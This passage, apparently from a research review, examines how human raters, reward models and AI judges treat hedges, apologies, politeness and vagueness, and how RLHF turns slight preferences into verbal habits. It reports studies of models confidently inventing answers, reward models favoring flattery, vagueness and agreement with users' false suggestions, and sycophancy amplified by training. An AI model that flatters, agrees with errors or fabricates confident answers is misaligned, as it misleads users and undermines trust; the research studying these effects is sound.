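There is little direct evidence about apologies, because neither Zhou and colleagues' word list nor Findeis and colleagues' standard traits covers them. The closest measure is the HH-RLHF feature that groups apologies with refusals and pleasantries. It appeared in 26% of pairs and carried a 3-point penalty. The apologies may not explain this small penalty, because these answers also failed to address the request.

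Movva and colleagues also print four examples from the Arena pairs with the clearest refusals. Two of the four refusals open with an apology, and all four lost to an answer that complied. This fits the idea that voters were rejecting the refusal rather than the "sorry", but four examples picked for being extreme can't establish it. To isolate the effect of the apology, researchers would need pairs of refusals that differ only in whether they apologise. Apologies for errors need a separate test, in which both answers correct the same mistake and only one apologises. None of these analyses measures apologies for errors separately, so they don't show whether raters reward them.

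There is more evidence about ordinary politeness. Findeis and colleagues found that PRISM's raters, unlike Arena's, preferred more polite and less casual language, although politeness is hard to judge consistently. Movva and colleagues likewise found that Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it. In HH-RLHF, responses that closed with a question such as "Anything else?" gained 8 points, and those that failed to acknowledge a user's thanks lost 5. Affirmations and good wishes had no effect.

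Raters disagree about soothing and softening language. PRISM's raters preferred generic emotional support to practical advice by 7 points, and Reddit users preferred anecdotes and encouragement to concrete guidance by 10. Community Alignment's raters penalized a focus on emotions and empathy by 5 points, but gave a 12-point advantage to answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism. Reddit users preferred a critical stance, so training on the Community Alignment and Reddit data together would reward a model both for softening criticism and for voicing it.

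### The "polite liar" argument

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that training on human ratings produces assistants that politely make things up. Raters choose fluent, complete answers and mark down "I don't know", so the model learns to sound informed whether or not it is. DeVilling draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. An assistant could produce bullshit in this sense without intending to deceive if its training rewarded the impression an answer made and gave no weight to accuracy.

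In one of DeVilling's examples, a model with no access to real-time data tells a user the exact time in Tokyo. When the user points this out, the model apologises and admits it can't know. In another, a model with no shipping records says a package should arrive within three to five business days.

The preference data support part of this. Raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, and Arena's voters favoured confident ones. Ouyang and colleagues also prioritised helpfulness over truthfulness in their training data, which is close to what DeVilling criticises.

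Other results count against the stronger versions of the claim. Raters preferred plain statements to ones with strengtheners, so they didn't reward displays of certainty. They also preferred plain statements, the kind of confidence DeVilling mostly has in mind, to hedged ones, but only by a small margin. PRISM's raters penalised definitive opinions. Arena's voters liked informality a lot, so the taste for politeness isn't universal.

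Training on human ratings rewards truth at least somewhat, so DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth "carries no gradient", meaning that a true answer earns no more than an equally impressive false one. On Arena, answers that the annotator judged more factually correct scored +0.11, about the same as more confident ones. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%). Some of that improvement may come from the example answers rather than the ratings, but it is hard to explain if the training did not reward truth at all.

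The model's reply in the package example is already hedged. It begins "Based on typical shipping times" and says that the package "should" arrive. A model can evidently invent an answer in cautious language as well as confident language, so persuading raters to like hedges more wouldn't necessarily stop it from inventing answers.

DeVilling's central claim is that raters often choose a confident falsehood over a hedged truth. DeVilling relies on earlier studies and a few transcripts, and the large datasets can't confirm the claim because neither Movva and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues checked which answers were true.

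## How do experiments separate phrasing from the quality of the answer?

An assistant that hedges when it is unsure will hedge mostly on its weaker answers. Raters who care only about correctness will then choose hedged answers less often. A low win rate for hedged answers could therefore come from their poor content rather than their phrasing.

The exam answers from Zhou and colleagues show how large this effect could be. Of the answers with hedges, 32% were correct, compared with 53% of those with strengtheners. Suppose raters compare one randomly picked answer of each kind, choosing the correct one if only one is correct and choosing at random otherwise. The hedged answer alone is correct 15% of the time (0.32 × 0.47). Both answers are right or both are wrong 49% of the time, and the hedged one wins half of those comparisons. In total, it wins just under 40% of comparisons, even though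 no rater penalised hedging. In the preference datasets, texts with hedges won about 47% of the time, so differences in quality could in principle explain the whole shortfall from 50%.

Raters can also seem to like hedging when they are really rewarding knowledge. On a disputed medical treatment, for example, the better-informed answer may well contain more hedges. To separate phrasing from quality, researchers either edit an answer so that only the phrase changes, or leave the answers alone and adjust the votes for differences in style.

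### Adding a hedge to the same answer

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used minimal pairs to test five reward models. Each answer appeared once as "The answer is ..." and once with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. The questions came from four standard test sets with known answers: GSM8K-MC (school maths), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of tasks). Three of the reward models came from the Skywork family, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa.

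Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that is capable of the task should rank the four possible answers like this:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

A correct answer is more useful without needless doubt, and any correct answer should rank above any wrong one. If the answer is wrong, a hedge at least warns the user.

Whether training rewards hedging depends on how the reward model scores it on right and wrong answers. Suppose an assistant is right with probability *p*, and hedging lowers its reward by *a* points when it is right and raises it by *b* points when it is wrong. Hedging then raises the average reward when (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*a*, or *p* < *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the assistant does best by hedging any answer that has less than a 75% chance of being right. But if the reward model scores the plain version higher even when the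 answer is wrong, *b* is negative, and hedging lowers the average reward however unsure the assistant is.

All five reward models had this fault. The table gives the range across the four test sets. For an ideal reward model, the percentages in the middle two columns would be close to 100.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Average loss of accuracy when the correct answer has a hedge |
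|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27.1 points |

In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and test set, the model usually scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the model usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

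A reward model could be right to penalise a hedge on an answer it can identify as correct, so Fein and colleagues separated the questions each model could answer from those it got wrong even without hedges. On the maths and MMLU questions, the three Skywork models scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one at least 95% of the time in both groups, so the penalty barely depended on whether the model could answer the question. It depended more on this in PlausibleQA, especially for AllenAI's model, which scored the plain version higher 85% of the time on questions it could answer and 24% of the time on those it couldn't.

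A related test replaced the hedge with a label, "confidence: low", "medium" or "high". A good reward model would prefer the high label on answers it had judged correctly and the low label on those it had judged incorrectly. The correlation between the preferred label and correctness was 0.35 for the best model, Skywork-Llama-8B, and about zero for DeBERTa.

Some of the apparent hedge penalty in the four newer reward models could be a penalty for extra words. "The answer is 42" has four words, and the hedged version has eleven. In a separate test on maths problems, Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions from about 171 words to 477, and these four models became less likely to choose them. Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy fell from 85% to 71%. DeBERTa's results are good evidence that length doesn't explain the whole effect, because padding raised its accuracy from 50% to 84% and it still gave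 hedged answers lower scores. Testing a third version of each answer, with neutral filler of the same length as the hedge, would show how much of the effect is due to length.

The experiment also used only one hedge, and a fairly strong one. A weaker hedge such as "probably" might lower the score less. No people judged these pairs, so the results show how the reward models score them but not whether human raters would agree.

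### An earlier probe, and AI judges

Two years earlier, Zhou and colleagues had tested the same DeBERTa reward model with 183 questions about capital cities and 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. This was useful early evidence that a reward model could penalise hedges heavily, but the scores are hard to interpret because the researchers gave the model unfinished sentences such as "I think it's", with no city after them.

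The missing answers probably exaggerated the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 points between plain statements and hedges would mean that the plain statement is preferred more than 99% of the time. When Fein and colleagues gave the same model complete answers, it scored the plain wrong answer higher in only 61 to 73% of pairs. The comparison is rough because the two studies also used different questions and hedges. DeBERTa had the smallest hedge penalty of the five models, and more recent reward models penalize hedges more.

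AI judges, the language models that developers often use in place of human raters, have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a test for judges that grade answers one at a time or in pairs. All the judges tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, marked down answers containing phrases that express a degree of certainty. They marked down expressions of uncertainty more than expressions of confidence, the same order that Zhou and colleagues found with their reward model.

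### Editing vagueness, flattery and agreement

Researchers can add a hedge to the front of an answer without changing the rest, but they have to rewrite the answer to make it vague or flattering. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one trait at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It then compared the choices of four reward models and three AI judges with human majority votes. Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs for each trait.

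The researchers used two measures. Skew is how often a reward model or judge prefers the exaggerated version. Miscalibration, which is unrelated to the earlier sense of calibration, is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. The results for flattery show why both are necessary. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on about 41% of the pairs.

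The reward models' rankings differed from people's in more than half of the vagueness pairs, mostly because the models scored the vague answer higher. In one example, the original answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version says, in a confident tone and without hedging, that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being.

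Together with Fein and colleagues' results, this suggests that reward models can give an answer a lower score for admitting doubt and a higher score for saying little that can be checked. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that raters penalise vague claims less because they are harder to prove wrong. But the two teams tested different reward models, and the questions used to test vagueness were all about research on language technology, so the contrast needs a direct test with both kinds of edit made to answers to the same questions.

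The exercise example also shows why vagueness is difficult to study as phrasing. The rewrite removed the mention of diabetes risk. Making an answer vaguer always removes some information, so a preference between the two versions is partly a preference about content.

To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept the possible answers fixed and added a line to the user's message suggesting one of them. They used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. Since the answers didn't change, their wording and quality can't explain this result, so the models were rewarding agreement itself.

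### Correcting for flawed rewrites

Language models rarely change only what they are told to change. A model asked to make an answer less apologetic may also fix its spelling, shorten it or make it more fluent. A reward model that gives higher scores to good spelling would then appear to penalize apologies.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of a hedge on an answer that has one, their method would have the rewriter remove the hedge and then put it back. The comparison is between the two rewrites, and the original drops out:

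effect of the hedge = r(hedge removed, then restored) − r(hedge removed)

If the rewriter fixes spelling every time, both of these versions have good spelling, and the effect of the spelling cancels.

The researchers tested the method on a trait that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, estimates from the double rewrite stayed near zero as the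 researchers added more typos, while those from the single rewrite became less accurate.

This correction also changes the results for real reward models. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that some of the "length bias" in earlier work may come from how people measured it. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double-rewriting method for their pairs.

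The method assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately from the trait under study. The first assumption looks doubtful for hedges. A model that removes "I'm not sure, but" may also sharpen the claim that follows, and one that adds the phrase may soften it. These opposite changes wouldn't cancel.

The measured effect also depends on which answers the researchers start from. Reber and colleagues distinguish between removing a trait from answers that have it and adding it to answers that don't, and the two effects can differ a lot. An assistant may hedge mainly on hard questions, where hedges are useful, but an experimenter who adds hedges to every answer will include many that no careful writer would use. Fein and colleagues measured the effect of added hedges, so the penalty they found may not fully apply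 to hedges that assistants produce themselves.

### Putting an apology in front of an unchanged answer

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested apologies with minimal pairs. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts on misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse material. The researchers collected answers from a range of models, then made a copy of each answer that differed only by opening with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." In the copy, a request for tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory would get the apology followed by the tweets.

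Eleven AI judges compared two versions of the same harmful text, one with an apology and one without, and had to choose the safer version or call a tie. A tie was the right verdict because the harmful content was identical. Each judge's score could range from −100, if it always chose the version without the apology, to +100, if it always chose the one with it. The scores ran from −49 for Cohere's Command R to +97 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Nine of the eleven judges clearly favoured the apology, and only Command R Plus, at −2, was close to neutral.

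The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where judges compared answers from two models and the researchers added the apology to every answer from one of them. That model's win rate changed by between −8 and +15 points. Adding a friendly closing offer of further help hardly changed these win rates, so judges weren't responding to every kind of courtesy.

The likely cause is the same confound that affects hedges. Assistants often apologise when they refuse unsafe requests, so a judge can score well by treating apologies as a sign of safety. Comparing a judge's verdicts with human ones won't necessarily expose this shortcut. If most of the safe answers in the test data contain an apology, a judge that assesses safety and one that only detects "sorry" will both agree with the human verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed with humans more often were not reliably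 better at ignoring the added text.

However, the added sentence contains both an apology and a refusal, and either could have swayed the judges. Testing "I'm sorry" and "I cannot respond to this" separately would show which one did. The experiment also covers only safety prompts and AI judges, so it provides little evidence of how people react to the apology, and it doesn't test apologies for errors.

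### Adjusting votes for style and tone

The other approach uses real votes on unedited answers. Chatbot Arena ranks models with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which each model, rather than each answer, has a score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post from the research group that started the site, describes how to add style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(q_A − q_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + ...)

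Here q_A and q_B are the two models' scores. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature of style, such as length, and each c is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The regression estimates all the scores and weights together from the votes.

For countable features, LMSYS divides the difference by the total:

z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

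It then rescales the result to make different features comparable. The division makes the measure proportional, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or about 0.33.

Suppose two models are equally good, but one has a warmer tone that adds 0.2 to the sum. Since σ(0.2) is about 0.55, the warmer model wins about 55% of the votes. A ranking that leaves out tone therefore scores the warmer model 0.2 higher. When the formula includes tone, it attributes the 0.2 to tone and the models get equal scores. This only works if tone varies separately from the model. If one model is always warm and every other model is always neutral, collecting more votes can't show whether people like the warmth or the model.

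In 2025 the site's later operator added emoji and tone, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the assistant's side of each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. These are the published weights:

| Feature | Style control (2024) | Style and sentiment control (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
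| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | not included | −0.004 |
| Very negative tone | not included | −0.003 |
| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |
| Neutral tone | not included | −0.026 |
| Positive tone | not included | 0.015 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |

Length has by far the largest effect. A one-unit increase in rescaled length shifts an even contest to roughly 56 to 44, while a one-unit increase in "very positive" shifts it to 50.7 to 49.3. Style control still moved some models a long way in the rankings, with Grok-2-mini falling from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rising from 16th to 10th.

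Tone appears to matter much more in the raw votes, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these rates also reflect every other difference between the answers, such as length and which model wrote them, so reading the 64% as the effect of cheerfulness would probably overestimate it. The weights can't be compared directly with these rates, because they also depend on how common each tone is.

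A feature's weight also depends on which other features are in the formula. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, lists had a weight of 0.111. Adding length cut this to 0.031, because answers with lists tend to be longer. The weight of a very positive tone was 0.042 when LMArena left out length and formatting, and 0.029 when it included them. A weight for hedges would depend on the other features in the same way.

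Tone is also hard to separate from content. One of LMArena's examples of a very negative tone is a reply to the question of when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The assistant correctly answers that this never happened, but unkindly calls the question nonsense. The example of a negative tone is a pedantic answer to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has, which gives seven when the correct answer is one. If answers with a negative tone are wrong more often, the weight for that tone will include a penalty for being wrong.

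Even the direction of an effect can depend on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The Arena team suspects this is because some users ask the assistant to "roast" them and prefer answers that do. A single weight for tone averages those conversations with ones where the same tone would be insulting.

### What the adjusted votes leave out

LMSYS and LMArena both warn that their results are observational and that hidden differences may remain. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better, so voters who prefer the reasoning will seem to prefer length.

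The formula can overstate how much voters dislike hedges because it gives each model one score for all its answers. That score adjusts for differences in quality between models, but not between answers from the same model. If an assistant hedges only its wrong answers, those answers will lose more often than its score predicts, and the regression will attribute the extra losses to hedging, even if voters only noticed the errors. Adding a measure of each answer's correctness would help, but many questions on the site have no agreed answer.

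Neither published version controls for hedges or apologies. LMSYS mentions refusal-related words as a feature that someone could add, but the 2024 version controls only for length and formatting. Controlling for tone is a poor substitute because a hedged answer can count as positive. LMArena's example of a positive tone begins "I think I can help you out!" and suggests a term the user "might be thinking of". An apology could presumably count as positive, neutral or negative depending on the words around it.

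LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials. To test hedges, such a trial would take real answers and randomly show each voter a version with or without the hedge. The two versions would differ only in the hedge, as in a minimal pair, but real users would judge them. Researchers would also not have to guess which other features to control for.

### When the hedge belongs in the answer

Even a perfect randomised trial would have trouble isolating the effect of phrasing when a hedge is part of the content. In "this drug probably lowers the risk of stroke", the word "probably" may report how strong the evidence is. If it does, deleting it makes the sentence wrong, and a rater who prefers the hedged version may be choosing it for its accuracy rather than its phrasing.

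Fein and colleagues avoided this by using questions with a single known answer, so that a user learns something about the speaker from a hedge but nothing about the subject. This makes the experiment clean but limits what the results cover. Someone who asks whether a new treatment works, or whether a neighbour is likely to sue, often needs an answer that includes the uncertainty. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests cover tasks with checkable answers and that many important tasks don't have them.

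### How hedges get into a dataset unnoticed

Hedges can also enter training data when nobody is studying them. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models to prefer harmful advice to see how far the preference would spread. They also trained a comparison version, meant to learn only politeness, on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which both answers were sound and the "chosen" one was more polite.

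A count of surface features showed that the paired answers differed in more than politeness. The polite answers averaged 6.05 hedge words, 37% more than the others' 4.43, and were 29% longer. In 41% of pairs, the polite answer had an exclamation mark and the other had none. The polite answers had about 4.4 hedge words per 100 tokens and the others about 4.1, so most of the extra hedging came with the extra length, but a reward model can still learn from the total number of hedge words.

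The training seems to have made the Llama-based reward model favor hedged answers more. The correlation between its preferences and which answer contained more hedges rose from only 0.07 to 0.26. The model also came to prefer harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs, up from none. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedging may be partly responsible, because the harmful answers in their test happened to contain more hedges. They also point out that the polite answers were less specific and that the harmful ones tended to be more reassuring, so the cause isn't certain.

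Reading a few pairs might not have revealed the imbalance in hedging, which appears only in the averages. In the example that Puri and Prakash print, about afternoon headaches, the polite answer thanks the user and sympathises, while the rejected one is full of phrases like "it might be useful to consider" and "in many cases". Anyone judging from that pair would conclude that the data trained the model to avoid hedges. The imbalance can be avoided. In the two harmful training sets, where the researchers deliberately controlled hedging, the numbers of hedge words in the chosen and rejected answers were within 3% of each other.

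## How does a slight preference in ratings become a habit of speech?

Raters who pick the more apologetic answer 55% of the time have only a slight preference for apologies, but an assistant trained on their choices could still apologise in almost half its answers. RLHF makes each answer more or less likely depending on its reward, rather than copying the raters' 55–45 split. The size of the change depends on how strongly the training optimises for reward.

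*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically how a slight preference in ratings becomes a habit. The paper is about agreement with a user's false belief, but its central formula holds for any measurable trait of an answer. The researchers did not test hedges or apologies, so applying the formula to them is an inference.

### How training reweights a model's answers

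For each prompt x, the exact solution to RLHF's trade-off between reward and drift is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the base model and β is the optimisation pressure. Z is the average of e^(β·r) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. So training multiplies the probability of each of the base model's answers by a weight that grows with its reward. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds against the other by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 5.

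Let g be 1 if an answer contains an apology and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the average of g is the base model's average of g · e^(β·r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average leaves

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the base model's answers. Z is always positive, so apologies become more common exactly when apologetic answers tend to have larger weights. The reason for the larger weights makes no difference. Apologies can spread because raters like them, or because they tend to appear in answers that raters like for something else, such as a clear correction.

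For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of base answers with the trait, m₁ is the average weight of those answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest.

### From 55% to a habit

Suppose 10% of the base model's answers contain an apology and raters prefer such answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Assume the apologetic answers have the same spread of scores as the others, shifted up by 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of an apology by e^(0.20β). The odds start at 10 to 90, or 0.11. At β = 5 they are multiplied by 2.7 and reach 0.30, so 23% of answers contain an apology.

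| Optimisation pressure (β) | Share with an apology if raters prefer it 55% of the time | Share if raters prefer it 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 4% |
| 10 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.2% |

In the right-hand column, raters chose the apologetic answer in 45 of every 100 comparisons, yet at β = 10 users would see an apology in only 1.5 of every 100 answers. Hedges may follow this pattern in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and if that means 45.5% against 54.5%, the preference is almost the same as the one in this column. The left-hand column shows how a small bonus for humility could have produced the over-hedging that Ouyang and colleagues noticed in InstructGPT.

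A β of 10 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.1, a common setting for DPO. But real training usually stops before reaching the exact solution, and the reward model's scores may exaggerate the raters' preferences. Fein and colleagues found reward models that scored wrong answers stated plainly above hedged ones in most pairs. Training against such a model would remove hedges much faster than the table suggests.

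### When the average points the wrong way

At low pressure, the change in the trait is roughly β · Cov(g, r), so apologies become more common as long as apologetic answers score higher on average. At higher pressure, the average may not predict the change, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward and a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh all the rest.

Suppose every answer without an apology scores 0. Of the apologetic answers, 95% are padded and score −0.5, while 5% correct a serious mistake gracefully and score 2. The apologetic answers average −0.375, and training at β = 1 reduces their share of all answers from 10% to 9.5%. But the share rises to 25% at β = 2 and to 69% at β = 3, where about 99% of the apologies are the graceful kind. Counting apologies would show the large increase, but not that the padded ones had almost disappeared.

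A similar problem affects the step from raters' choices to reward, because an answer can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward. Suppose the apologetic answer wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the apology replaces an answer the user urgently needs. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average reward is about 0.09 points lower than its rival's, because a near-certain loss counts for much more on the reward scale than a mild win. Shapira and colleagues make this point about agreement with users. It means that an overall win rate, such as those in the preference datasets, doesn't show whether training will encourage a style of answer or discourage it.

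### Habits that the starting model lacks

The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the base model never shows a trait, so reweighting can't create the trait. Reweighting also adds little to the frequency of very rare traits. With the same 55% preference, a phrase that appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers would appear in about 7 of every 10,000 at β = 10. A language model gives almost any phrase some tiny probability, but a phrase that never appears in the answers produced during training can't be rewarded, because the reward model scores only those answers.

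Fine-tuning on example answers can give a model a preference that the base model lacks. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tracked one word through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developer published a copy after each stage. Each copy was asked about 200 times to pick a word. The base model never said "serendipity", but after fine-tuning on example answers it was the model's most common choice, at 14%. DPO then reduced its share to 7%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but a random-word tool in those examples returned it more often than any other word.

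In that case, preference training weakened a habit that the example answers had introduced. The stock apology at the start of a refusal could easily have come from example answers too, since some developers write it into theirs. For such a habit, the "base model" in the formula is the model after fine-tuning, in which the apology may already be common.

### Does the reward gap predict the direction?

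Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

They then selected more strongly for high reward using best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Larger values of N made the selected answers more sycophantic where agreement had the higher average score, and less sycophantic where correction did. The researchers had measured the reward gaps on answers from a different model, so the test did not simply reuse the same scores. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

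This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size, because the theory assumes that the reward model is trained on unlimited data and that training reaches the exact solution. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, so it can't show whether a habit learned on some prompts spreads to others.

### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents the spread of a verbal habit in the company's models, which increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors starting with GPT-5.1. After its launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

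The habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality that users could select and that was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were nearly 80 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher. This fits the covariance condition because the creature words tended to appear in answers with higher rewards, which could happen without anyone intending to reward those words.

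The instructions and the reward explain the goblin habit in the Nerdy personality, but goblins also became more common elsewhere. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The reweighting formula can't produce this because it treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same network for every prompt, so what it learns in one setting can carry over to another.

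Developers reinforced the habit by reusing model answers as examples for further fine-tuning. Training had already made goblins more common in the answers, and fine-tuning on some of them made models more likely to mention goblins again. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

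The formula shows why reuse is so effective. If a second model imitates the first perfectly and is then trained on the same reward, again at β = 5, the share in the apology example rises from 10% to 23% in the first round and to 45% in the second, the same as after a single round at β = 10. A third round would raise it to 69%. The drift penalty doesn't prevent this, because each new round measures drift from where the last one ended.

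OpenAI could inspect its own rewards, training samples and live traffic, so this case is much better documented than one outsiders could assemble. But it isn't direct evidence about human raters, because OpenAI describes a reward designed to encourage a personality and doesn't say that people's ratings produced it. The 76.2% figure shows how consistently the reward favoured creature words, but not how strongly. To fix the problem, OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered the training data, so its account doesn't separate their effects.

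### Can a slight preference explain overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to connect human preferences to words such as "nuanced" and "underscore". They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, the base model and Llama Instruct, and had each continue them. Instruct had gone through assistant training that included DPO. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's.

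To see whether people like the words that Instruct favoured, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants, most of them in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants compared pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of these words and one with few. After excluding careless responses, the researchers had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% were for the version with more of the words.

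The experiment shows a slight preference, but one too small to explain the increase. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1, which would multiply a rare word's frequency by about 2.6 at β = 10. An 85-fold increase would need a β of about 46. Even this calculation overstates the effect of a single "nuanced", because participants were responding to whole abstracts full of such words. The 85-fold figure is also imprecise, because the base model's rate of 0.6 per million amounts to one or two uses in its whole output.

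The result for "nuanced" is even harder to explain. Participants chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison and call for more data. If the result holds up, training on preferences like these would have made the word rarer. The actual raters may have had different tastes, or the word may have come from another part of the training.

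Llama Instruct also differs from the base model in instruction tuning, training to use software tools and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause overused words, so human feedback is the most plausible explanation. The "serendipity" result weakens that argument, because in that case the example answers introduced the habit. Juzek and Ward's earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), listed the original training text and the fine-tuning data as rival explanations, and noted that developers hadn't published the information needed to decide between them.

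Other studies of verbal habits have the same problem. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the overuse of emphatic self-correction, as in "not a setback but an opportunity". It calls RLHF probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that its measurements can't show whether it is, because they compare people with assistants rather than a base model with its trained version.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares a model's em dash use before and after assistant training. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words as a base model and none after assistant training, whereas an OpenAI model used 14. The paper concludes that RLHF determines whether the habit grows or shrinks. That is possible, but the Llama base model's rate comes from four dashes in 8,186 words, and without OpenAI's base model nobody can tell how much OpenAI's training added.

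### Hedges before and after training

Zhou and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind for hedges. They compared three models from the GPT-3 family (a base model, one fine-tuned on example answers and one trained with RLHF) and also compared Llama 2 base models with their chat versions. The base and fine-tuned models produced more hedges than strengtheners, and the reverse was true of the RLHF models.

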